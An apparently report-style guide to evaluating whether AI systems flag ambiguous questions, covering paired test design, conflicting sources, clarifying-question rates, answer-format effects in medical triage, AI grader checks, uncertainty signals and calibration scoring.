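Each ambiguous question should be paired with a settled one that is on the same topic and as similar as possible. If the ambiguous questions were all about contested treatments and the settled ones about anatomy, a system could pass by flagging anything that sounded controversial. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) has a model find the phrase that limits a clear question to one answer, such as a year or an edition number, and then write an ambiguous version that differs as little as possible. AusClinBench, the benchmark on Australian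 clinical rules, also uses pairs.

Deleting a year produces a missing detail that the user could supply, so a pair that tests unresolved ambiguity has to change the rule instead. For the heating grant, one settled version could add that only people with their main address at the home count as living there, so the pensioner qualifies. Another could add that anyone who regularly sleeps there counts, so she doesn't. Using both stops a system from learning that settled cases always end in approval. The ambiguous version should also contain an extra sentence that doesn't affect the answer, such as how the council pays the grant. Otherwise a system could identify the settled versions by the length of the rule. The panel has to confirm that each settled version has only one valid answer.

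### Two sources that disagree

Many systems now search the web or a company's files before they answer, so a test should also cover disagreements between documents. The ambiguous half of a pair uses two authoritative, current sources that disagree, and the settled half uses two that disagree because one is wrong or out of date.

For example, the system could receive two guidelines on how long to continue a preventive treatment, one giving 10 years and the other 5. The question and the recommendations are the same in both versions of the test. In the ambiguous version, the guidelines come from two medical societies of equal standing, and both apply to the patient. In the settled version, the 5-year guideline is a later edition that replaces the 10-year one. A good reply to the ambiguous version gives both durations and explains that the societies disagree, while a good reply to the settled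 version gives 5 years, as in the question about rheumatic fever.

Both halves of the test need a disagreement, because a system could otherwise pass by flagging every case where documents differ. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) studied a related problem, in which a supplied text conflicts with what the model already knows. For each question, they varied only the text, which was right, incomplete, wrong, or a mixture of right and wrong, and measured how far it shifted the predictions of Llama, an open model. When the text was wrong, the average shift was 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it was also wrong, so the size of a disagreement did not show which source to believe.

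The system must also be able to work out which source is wrong. If two documents give different figures and nothing in them shows which is out of date, only the test maker knows which figure is correct. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* avoids this problem by starting with 96 searches whose results agree and rewriting one result in each to give a plausible wrong answer. The other results then show that it is wrong. When asked to classify the conflict, Gemini 3.8 Flash identified misinformation in 52% of the altered sets of results and 3% of the originals. A disclosure test could use the same sets with an ordinary question and check whether the reply presents the planted error as a legitimate alternative.

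Two other checks in that paper help with building pairs. Removing publication dates made no measurable difference to accuracy, which suggests that models recognise old sources from phrases such as "former". A system may therefore not notice that a guideline is outdated if only its date shows this. Gemini classified 9.4% of searches differently when the order of the results changed, compared with 3.4% when nothing changed, so testers should run each pair with the documents in both orders.

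*DRAGged into Conflicts* specifies a different expected response for each type of conflict. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded as expected to 78% of queries without a conflict and 74% of those with outdated or false sources, but only 36% of those with conflicting opinions or research. Replies to contested questions often gave only one view or strongly favoured it, while many replies to settled questions hedged or listed several answers.

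When the prompt named the type of conflict, the score on contested questions rose to 88%. The model could write a suitable reply but often didn't recognise that the question called for one. When the model instead had to work out the type itself first, the score rose to 73%, but the score on queries without a conflict fell slightly, from 78% to 75%.

### Recognising ambiguity and raising it unasked

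A system may fail to flag ambiguity because it doesn't recognise it, or because it recognises it and answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, of which 575 were ambiguous and 425 settled. Ten models answered every question and, under a separate prompt, judged whether it was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5 nano, recorded whether each answer contained a clarifying question. These are the results for five of the models, without any retrieved text:

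| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Settled questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions that led to a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Nine of the ten models judged more than half of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, yet none asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognise ambiguity to some extent but seldom show this unless asked, perhaps because training rewards answers that people find helpful.

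The gap is probably smaller than it appears in these figures. The models also labelled many settled questions ambiguous (middle column), so part of their apparent recognition of ambiguity is a tendency to choose that label when asked. The prompt may have increased this tendency by describing the model as an expert at analysing ambiguity.

The last column also leaves out some flags. One of Su and Cardie's examples is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. A reply that named all three actresses would be a full flag, but their scheme would record it only as an answer. The scheme has codes for refusing, asking and answering, but none for listing several answers or stating an assumption. The models' instructions to answer directly may also have discouraged questions.

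Most of the ambiguity in these questions comes from a missing year, place or version, which the user could supply. The results are therefore more informative about clarifying questions than about cases that remain ambiguous when all the facts are known.

Su and Cardie repeated the experiment with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on settled questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The models asked clarifying questions even less often. On ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%.

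The effect on recognition depends on which settled questions one uses for comparison. AmbigQA also contains rewrites of the ambiguous questions, each with a single reading. GPT-4o judged these shares to be ambiguous:

| Questions | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 80.3% | 62.4% |
| Settled, on other topics | 61.9% | 35.8% |
| Rewrites with one reading | 65.4% | 53.9% |

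With the passages, GPT-4o got better at distinguishing ambiguous questions from settled ones on other topics, and the gap grew from 18 to 27 percentage points. But it got worse at distinguishing them from their own rewrites, and that gap shrank from 15 to 9 points. Seven of the other nine models changed in the same directions, some only slightly. This is probably because the passages for a rewrite still mention the other versions, and the models respond to that variety more than to the question. A test without same-topic partners would have shown only the improvement.

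### Whether newer models ask more

All ten of those models date from 2025 or earlier. Dutta and colleagues' experiment included AmbigQA and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They turned 1,142 ambiguous questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each meaning the user might have in mind. When given no hint that the questions were ambiguous, the models tended to answer in the first turn. Claude made an average of 0.88 wrong assumptions about the user's meaning per conversation, and GPT-5.4 made 0.81.

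Telling GPT-5.4 to ask when it detected ambiguity cut its wrong assumptions to 0.28 per conversation. But repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83, and the average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns. The share of conversations with no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions fell from 32% to 25%. After reviewing where earlier conversations had gone wrong, the researchers wrote a more detailed prompt, which raised that share to 39%.

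This confirms that newer models still tend to assume one reading of a question and answer that. It doesn't replicate the gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it, because Dutta and colleagues never asked the models to judge whether a question was ambiguous. Their test also had no settled questions, so it can't show how often the instruction to ask would cause false flags.

Newer models don't always ask for clarification more often than older ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models received instructions for placing pieces, and some of the instructions were ambiguous. In the text version of the task, GPT-4.1 asked on 1.6% of turns, GPT-5 on 23.8%, and the later GPT-5.5 on 8.8%.

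The software around a model also affects how often it asks for clarification. Huang and colleagues gave agents 48 tasks, each in a complete version and six versions with ambiguous or missing information. They combined five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and tools. How often the agents asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models. A test result therefore applies to a particular product and its settings, and may not hold for the same model elsewhere.

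### How the answer format changes the result

Many benchmarks require a letter as the answer because letters are easy to score. In medical triage, this format can change the result substantially. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Their prompt required one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now), and ruled out clarifying questions.

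*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) first compared letter and prose answers to a description of an asthma attack. Five models each answered 25 times with a letter and 25 times in prose. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of its 25 letter answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time in prose. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

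They then ran six models on the original study's 60 case descriptions, and the effect reversed. Only four of the descriptions were unambiguous emergencies. The share of answers that rated those four below emergency level was:

| Wording of the case | Answer format | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Prose | 50% |
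| Patient's own style | Letter only | 21% |

The 50% figure makes the prose answers to the patient-style messages look more careless than they were. Two AI graders had to turn each answer into a letter, and they coded every miss as C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But the typical advice was to be seen the same day. No single letter can express what the models advised for a possible diabetic emergency, which was to check glucose and ketones immediately and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them.

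The results don't show how much of the difference comes from grading, because the models wrote a new answer for each format and may also have given different advice. In an earlier version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues blamed the format rather than the models' ability, but they have since narrowed that claim.

A test that forces the model to answer with a single letter can't measure disclosure, because the model has no way to flag an ambiguity. Such a test would have missed that, by a keyword count, 60% of the prose answers made more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a direct question.

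Grading can also hide a flag without changing the accuracy score. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of three open models, added a fifth code, "deferred", for answers that depended on missing clinical information. Both AI graders gave this code to four of the 60 prose answers from Gemma 3 12B, and a clinician judged three of the four appropriate. When the graders had to choose among the original four letters, all four answers counted as correct. Accuracy was the same under both schemes, but only the five-code version showed that the model had left the decision open.

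Even a request about style can keep a system from flagging ambiguity. When Ellinger and Groh added "Respond in simple language" to their ambiguous questions, about 97% of replies were direct answers with no hedge or clarifying question.

The main version of a disclosure test should therefore ask the question as a user would and let the system answer in prose. If researchers also need a single decision, they can save and code the first reply, then ask for the decision in a second message. Running a forced-choice version separately would show how much the format affects what that system discloses.

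### Checking an AI grader

Coding thousands of replies by hand is slow, so most of these studies used a language model as the grader. To check it, two people should independently code a sample of replies with the same instructions, without seeing the grader's codes. The grader can then be judged against how often the two people agree with each other. In *AmbiSteer* (2026), two people agreed on 91% of 100 replies to questions about images, while the grader agreed with one of them on 90% and with the other on 89%. Ellinger and Groh's grader matched human codes on 98% of 500 replies, but only one person had coded them, so this figure can't be compared with agreement between people.

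Raw agreement can be misleading when one code is much more common than the others. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, the grader agreed with the human majority on 92% of 100 answers. But about 90% of the answers showed the expected behaviour, so a grader that approved everything would have scored about 90% too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

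Here kappa was only 0.46 out of a possible 1.

If only 3% of replies contain a flag, a random sample of 100 will include about three, and a grader that never records a flag will still agree with people on about 97% of the sample. The sample should therefore include extra replies that the grader recorded as flags, extra replies to ambiguous cases, and replies with borderline wording. The report should give the share of real flags the grader missed and the share of its recorded flags that were wrong.

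Difficult replies can reveal problems that an average hides. In the triage study, the two AI graders disagreed on only 11.5% of prose answers, but they disagreed on 11 of 24 in a sample that deliberately included difficult ones. A physician then reviewed 15 contested answers, judging separately what each one literally recommended and what advice would have been appropriate. The physician agreed with at least one grader about the recommendation every time, but the physician's view of the appropriate advice fell within the answer key's accepted range only six times. Most of the dispute was about the answer key, which a better grader wouldn't fix. People who check a disclosure grader should likewise code what the reply tells the user before they consider whether it is good advice.

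A small change to the grader can change the results a lot. *DRAGged into Conflicts* reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash, without its thinking mode, responded as expected to 65.7% of queries. The later paper used the same model and answer prompt on most of the same queries and reported 87.9%. Both studies used the same model as the grader but gave it different instructions and examples, and the later researchers say their grader was more lenient. The hosted model may also have changed. Giving the model a predicted conflict type before it answered raised its score by 3.7 points with the later paper's grader but lowered it by 1.5 points with a second grader. Running two graders, preferably from companies other than the tested system's developer, shows which findings depend on the grader.

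Some grader errors can be found without human labeling. Su and Cardie defined "only answered" as an answer with no refusal and no clarifying question. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions, their grader recorded an answer in 99.5% of replies, a clarifying question in 0.3% and a refusal in none. By that definition, at least 99.2% should have been "only answered", but the grader reported 91.7%. So the grader misapplied the definition in at least 7.5% of replies, many times the rate of clarifying questions. The simplest fix is to have the grader record only whether each reply contains an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal, and to use ordinary code to combine those labels.

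## What confidence scores and repeated sampling can reveal

When a system answers an ambiguous case without flagging it, its repeated answers or confidence scores may still show signs of the second reading. Asked 20 times whether the pensioner qualifies for the heating grant, it might answer yes 16 times and no four times, or answer yes every time but report only 60% confidence. If these signs reliably marked ambiguous cases, a developer could use them to trigger a flag, and a tester could use them to check whether a system had detected the conflict without flagging it. But researchers designed most of these signals to predict mistakes, which limits what they reveal about ambiguity.

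### Four signals

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and a number from 0 to 100 for how likely that answer is to be right. On a settled question, 60% means a 40% chance of a mistake. On the heating grant, 60% could mean either that the model is unsure what the rule says or that it expects 60% of officers to approve the claim.

The second signal is the spread of repeated answers. Tomov and colleagues sample 30 answers to each question and have another model check which ones imply each other, so that "Yes, she qualifies" and "The council should approve the claim" are grouped together. They add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals to sum to one, and calculate the entropy of those totals, which is called "semantic entropy". A wide spread should show that the model is guessing.

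Measuring disagreement among several models works on a similar principle, since models with different training should agree on what they have learned and differ where they are guessing. The usual score averages the models' answer distributions and measures how far each one is from that average. If one model always approves the grant and another always denies it, the score is 0.69, the maximum for two models. If both approve it half the time, their distributions are identical and the score is 0.

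The fourth signal comes from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each of its layers produces as it processes a question. Researchers record these at the end of the question, before the answer begins, and train a small predictor, called a probe, to estimate from them how wrong the answer will be. A probe might detect uncertainty that the written answer doesn't show.

### Why spread can't separate ambiguity from ignorance

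Tomov and colleagues compare a model's answers with a true distribution of answers. For a settled question, the true distribution puts 100% on the right answer, and for an ambiguous one it is divided among the valid answers. Let *t* be an answer's true share and *p* the probability that the model gives it. Total uncertainty then has two parts:

−Σ *t* ln *p* = −Σ *t* ln *t* + Σ *t* ln(*t*/*p*)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures ambiguity. The second is the divergence of the model's distribution from the true one, which measures the model's error and is 0 only if the two distributions match. Better training can reduce the second term but not the first.

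Four examples with two possible answers show how the parts combine:

| Model's answers | True distribution | Spread of model's answers | Ambiguity | Model's error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 50/50 | 100/0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95/5 | 50/50 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.52 |
| 95/5 | 100/0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A model that splits its answers 50–50 has no error if the true split is 50–50, but is off by ln 2, or about 0.69, if only one answer is right. Its answers are identical in the two cases, so the cases cannot be distinguished by any score calculated from those answers. A narrow spread is no more informative, because the 95/5 model is either almost perfect on a settled question or heavily one-sided on an evenly divided one.

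The argument works for any set of *K* possible answers. The truth might match the model's distribution exactly, which makes the error 0. Or the only right answer might be the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability. That probability is at most 1/*K*, so the error is then at least ln *K*.

Comparing models doesn't solve the problem. The two models that always disagree about the grant average 50–50, which is right if officers are evenly divided. Two models that always approve it agree completely, but both miss the other reading.

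Confidence scores and repeated sampling work when every question has one right answer. A model that splits 50–50 between two answers can't be right more than half the time, so a wide spread guarantees a sizeable error. A model with a narrow spread could be confidently wrong, but accurate models seldom are. Success on ordinary quiz questions is therefore weak evidence of how a signal will perform on contested ones.

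A model could match the true distribution perfectly and still not disclose the disagreement. Eight of the ten benefits officers would approve the heating grant, so a model that approved it in 80% of runs would have no error by this measure. But each claimant sees only one run. One in five would be refused, and none would learn that officers disagree.

### How the signals performed

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues built two sets of questions with several right answers, MAQA∗ (468 questions) and AmbigQA∗ (2,553). They estimated the true distribution of answers to each question by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the question's key terms. For a question asking for one component of the "fire triangle", they found heat 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times, a split of 35%, 36% and 29%. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions.

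These counts measure how often people write about an answer, not how many competent judges accept it. A model that always answers "heat" is always right, yet has a large error by this measure. The datasets are therefore better for testing the theory than for testing disclosure.

The experiment covered three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a raw version and a version trained to follow instructions. The score is the probability that a signal correctly ranks two questions by the size of the model's error, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TriviaQA, whose questions have one right answer each, served as the comparison. The ranges cover the six versions:

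| Signal | TriviaQA | MAQA∗ | AmbigQA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Spread, with more weight on relevant words | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Whether a suggested answer changes the model's own | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
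| Probe with a small neural network | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Tomov and colleagues call performance on ambiguous questions close to random. That is accurate for MAQA∗, where disagreement among models fell from one of the best signals to chance level. It slightly understates performance on AmbigQA∗, where many questions have one dominant answer and so resemble settled ones. On the most ambiguous questions, several signals were reversed, with a wider spread accompanying a smaller error.

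The signals also got worse as models improved. On MAQA∗, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.69 for the smallest version of Gemma 3 to 0.52 for the largest. The smallest version often can't give any of the valid answers, so variation in its responses does reflect a lack of knowledge. The largest can give more of them, so its responses can also vary because several answers are valid.

Training models to follow instructions also left almost no variation in their answers to most questions, even when several answers were right. People use these instruction-trained versions, so asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly may not reveal ambiguity. Similarly, in the experiment on split appeals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same party all 20 times in most cases that had divided the judges. In medicine, repeated answers have also failed to track disagreement among physicians.

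The findings above concern how well these signals detect a model's errors. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the signals can also identify ambiguous questions. The best signal was right 58% of the time, but 53% of the questions were ambiguous, so labelling every question ambiguous would have done almost as well. Repeated sampling can still help a system avoid wrong answers. For deciding which questions the model should answer, counting how many of 10 samples repeated its main answer worked better than using the model's own probabilities.

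Stated confidence percentages may do better when a question is vague. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single answer, one had several acceptable answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacked a key detail, such as a question about when "that building" was built that didn't identify the building. Three models almost always answered the vague questions as though they were clear.

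Goloburda and colleagues then mixed the vague questions with the single-answer ones and checked how well each signal identified the bad responses. Stated confidence was the best type of signal for one model and the second best for another. So a model can report less confidence in its answer to a vague question without indicating in the answer that the question is vague. Similarly, Su and Cardie found that models can label a question ambiguous but seldom ask about it.

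However, stated confidence helped little on questions with several right answers. The vague questions lack a detail the user could supply, and the dataset has no cases like the heating grant, where the facts are complete and the valid answers conflict.

### Whether a model can summarise its own answers

A percentage doesn't tell the user what the other possible answers are. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether a model can describe the answers it would give if someone sampled it many times. Their measure, which gave the paper its later title, *SelfReflect*, works like a fill-in-the-gap exercise:

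1. Sample 50 answers from the model, and have it write a summary of the possible answers.
2. Sample another answer and hide one word.
3. Have a judge model guess the word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers.
4. Measure how far the two sets of guesses differ, and average over many words, answers and questions.

A lower score is better, because a summary that contains the same information as the 50 answers leads to the same guesses. The measure can detect small omissions. It gave a better score to a complete summary than to one that left out some possibilities and details 94% of the time.

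Kirchhof and colleagues applied it to 16 models and 3,000 factual questions. They compared a plain answer with three kinds of summary. These are the scores, in thousandths, for three of the larger models:

| Model | Plain answer | Asked to list the possibilities | Asked to reason first, then list | Shown 20 of its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
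| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking these models to list the possibilities produced a worse match than taking their plain answer, and having them reason first made it worse still. Four models trained specifically to reason did no better.

Qwen2.5 72B made two opposite errors. On 46% of the questions, its sampled answers differed but its plain answer gave only one of them. On 36%, its sampled answers all agreed, but the summary it wrote after reasoning offered alternatives. Telling a model to mention other possibilities can therefore replace the first error with the second.

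Showing each model 20 of its own answers improved the score for 15 of the 16 models. On a shared set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B scored 88 when it summarised its own samples, and people who summarised the same samples scored 90. The models could evidently summarise their answers well, but they couldn't predict those answers without sampling.

A developer could build this into a product, but each reply would take about three times as long. It would show a single user variation that is otherwise visible only across many runs. But the summary describes what the model might say, including its mistakes. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a model that usually names Paris as the main city of France but sometimes names Toulouse or Marseille. A faithful summary would include all three, and a disclosure test would have to count that as a false flag. The method also can't reveal a reading that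 never appears in the samples.

### Readings the model doesn't know

*What Is a Clarification?*, published in October 2026 by a group that includes Tomov, starts from that last limit. Its example is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model with information about both films can give two answers, while a model with information about only the later film can give one. In the paper, "world ambiguity" is the number of valid answers, and "model ambiguity" is the number that a particular model can give.

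Most earlier work treated ambiguity as a property of the question alone. According to the paper, this can't determine how a model should respond, because two models may be able to give different valid answers to the same question. Under the paper's proposal, a model should ask for clarification if it can give several valid answers, answer if it can give one, and decline if it can give none.

To estimate which answers a model can give, the paper uses a method called CircleClar:

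1. Ask the model several times to list every plausible answer.
2. For each answer, have the model rewrite the question so that only this answer is correct.
3. Put the rewritten question to the model several times, and keep the answer if the model reliably returns to it.

For the snake, the answer "Sterling Holloway" should lead to a clarified question about the 1967 film, and the answer to that question should again be Holloway. This check avoids part of the earlier impossibility result, which covers only what one can calculate from a model's answers to a single question, because the clarified questions provide new evidence. If a model splits evenly on the original question but answers each clarified version consistently, the split probably comes from ambiguity in the question. If it still splits on the clarified versions, the model probably lacks the information to answer. Consistent answers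 can still be false, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time.

CircleClar recovered the answers best in seven of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Most existing ambiguity scores were close to chance at predicting whether a model could give two or more valid answers.

A simpler comparison from the same experiments is more useful to a test maker. On 100 carefully checked questions, the researchers sampled each model 50 times, then separately asked it once to list all plausible answers. They scored both sets of answers against the valid answers the model could give when the question was clear. The scores run from 0 to 100 and penalise missing and wrong answers.

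| Model | 50 samples | One request for a list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B | 44 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62 | 68 |

For the two stronger models, one direct request recovered the answers better than 50 samples did. This seems to conflict with Kirchhof and colleagues' finding that models described their answers better after sampling, because the two measures differ. Theirs scores a summary on how well it matches what the model tends to say, while this one scores it on listing valid answers that the model is able to give, which for a strong model can include answers it almost never gives unless asked for them.

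The panel's label must still determine whether the system passes a disclosure test, but the model's own list of readings can help explain a failure. If the second reading is missing from the list, the system needs better knowledge or a search tool. If the reading is on the list but not in the ordinary reply, the system failed to disclose it.

A model may be able to flag readings it cannot answer. For example, it might know that there are two *Jungle Book* films without knowing the earlier cast, and could still say that the answer depends on the film. *What Is a Clarification?* acknowledges that its measure leaves out such cases. Gaps in a model's memory also matter less for a question like the one about the heating grant, where the prompt contains the rule and the facts.

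### Training a model to give several answers

Standard reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct answer, which encourages it to always give the answer most likely to earn the reward. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to write three different answers in one reply, earning a point for each valid one. In a second version, the model also states its confidence in each answer and loses points equal to the average squared difference between each confidence and the result, which is 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one.

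Suppose that a reply lists tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis with confidences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and that the first two are valid. The reward is

2 − (0.6² + 0.7² + 0.3²) ÷ 3 = 1.69

Confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would score 1.99. When several answers can be valid at once, good confidences may add up to more than 1.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on DDXPlus, a collection of patient descriptions with lists of plausible diagnoses. For comparison, they trained the same model to give one diagnosis and sampled it three times.

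| Training | Correct diagnoses per set of three | First diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.62 | 50% |
| Three answers | 0.79 | 42% |
| One answer with a confidence | 0.65 | 55% |
| Three answers with confidences | 0.77 | 43% |

(For the models trained to give one answer, the right-hand column refers to one of the three samples.)

The new training found more of the plausible diagnoses but made the first one less accurate. On programming tasks, though, the accuracy of the first answer rose from 29% to 49%, so the training doesn't always reduce it. The lists of diagnoses were still poor. On average, only 0.79 of the three diagnoses in a list matched the answer key, although a match required exact wording, so some good diagnoses may have been counted as wrong.

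The stated confidences were accurate on diagnosis, where those for the first answer differed from the observed accuracy by about one percentage point on average. They were much less accurate on general-knowledge questions from which the researchers had removed some of the necessary information. The correct answer to these questions was among the three answers only 27% of the time, but the confidences tended to add up to 1, as though one of the three had to be right. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a tendency that training didn't remove.

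This training gets a model to show alternative answers, but it doesn't yet teach it to flag ambiguity. The model gives three answers to every question, so when a question is settled, at least two of them are wrong or redundant. The experiments didn't test whether the model can identify settled questions and give only one answer to each. Its lists also don't explain why the answers differ. A list of possible diagnoses usually reflects missing information, which further tests could supply, whereas the claimant in the heating grant case needs to know that the rule has two meanings.

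### Directions inside the model

Probes like those of Tomov and colleagues look for signs of error, but Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, looked for signs of ambiguity. They paired ambiguous sentences with clear rewrites, recorded a model's activations for both, and averaged the differences. This average is a "direction", a pattern in the activations that distinguishes the ambiguous sentences from the clear ones.

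Adding the direction to a model's activations made it more inclined to call a sentence ambiguous, and subtracting it did the reverse. The effect was weak, though stronger for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones. Adding the direction could also mislead the model. In one example, the model first said, correctly, that there was no ambiguity in a question about when the current Dalai Lama was born. With the direction added, it called the wording slightly ambiguous because different people have held the title.

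Nikas and colleagues then used the directions in a training method called DART, which penalises changes to the activations that don't lie along them. They measured how far a model's confidence was from its actual accuracy. For Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, the errors were:

| Version | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 |
| Direction added, no training | 0.458 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 |
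| Ordinary training | 0.127 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 |

Ordinary training alone achieved about nine tenths of the improvement. The ambiguity directions did better than random ones, so they appear to carry some useful information. But Nikas and colleagues warn that they may not have isolated ambiguity, because they didn't compare these directions with ones for difficulty or general uncertainty.

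The results also concern the model's confidence in a single answer, and calibration is hard to interpret when competent judges disagree about which answer is right. Nikas and colleagues didn't measure whether the trained models mentioned a second reading more often.

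## Scoring flags and probabilities

Flags and stated probabilities need different scores, and flags are simpler. Suppose a council gives a system 1,000 benefit claims. According to the reference labels, 200 of them are ambiguous, and for 120 of those the choice of reading changes the decision. The system flags 150 claims:

| | Claims | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, decision changes | 120 | 72 | 48 |
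| Ambiguous, same decision | 80 | 18 | 62 |
| Settled | 800 | 60 | 740 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |

The detection rate is the share of ambiguous claims that the system flags, here 90 of 200, or 45%. For ambiguous claims where the reading changes the decision, the rate is 72 of 120, or 60%. The false flag rate is the share of settled claims that the system flags, here 60 of 800, or 7.5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 150, or 60%.

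For claimants, the number of ambiguous cases the system doesn't flag may matter more than any of these rates. If the system gives a single answer whenever it doesn't raise a flag, it answers 110 ambiguous cases without mentioning the ambiguity. In 48 of them, another valid reading would have led to a different decision, and a claimant who was refused would have no hint that an appeal might succeed. In the other 62, the valid readings conflict but lead to the same decision. A tester who reported only the 45% would miss that the system flags 60% of the cases where the ambiguity affects the decision and 22.5% of the rest.

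Overall accuracy is a poor summary. The system handles 830 of the 1,000 claims correctly (90 correct flags and 740 settled claims left alone), which is 83%. A system that never raises a flag would score 80%.

Precision needs care because it depends on how common ambiguity is. Let *r* be the share of claims that are ambiguous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false flag rate. Then

precision = *rd* ÷ (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

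With the same detection rate of 45% and false flag rate of 7.5%, the average results for three collections of 1,000 claims would be:

| Ambiguous claims | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5 | 71.25 | 24% |
| 200 | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| 500 | 225 | 37.5 | 86% |

The last row corresponds to a test that pairs every ambiguous case with a settled one. If an office used the same system and only 5% of its claims were ambiguous, about three in four flags would be false. It therefore makes sense to take the detection and false flag rates from the test, and to calculate precision using an estimate of how common ambiguity is where people will use the system. This still assumes that the office's ambiguous claims are about as easy to spot as those in the test.

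### Scoring a stated probability of ambiguity

A system can state how likely a claim is to be ambiguous instead of only flagging it. Suppose it uses four probability levels for the same 1,000 claims, and the 150 it flagged were those it put at 60% or above.

| Stated probability | Claims | Ambiguous | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 5% | 0 |
| 20% | 250 | 80 | 32% | 12 points |
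| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 10 points |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |

In this calibration table, the system is too confident at the two higher levels and not confident enough at 20%. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap weighted by the number of claims at each level. Here it is 0.25 × 12 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.05 × 10 = 4.5 points.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the system's stated probability that a claim is ambiguous and the correct label, which is 1 for ambiguous and 0 for settled. If the system gives a claim a 90% probability, the squared difference is 0.01 if the claim is ambiguous and 0.81 if it is settled. The mean over all 1,000 claims is 0.121, and lower is better.

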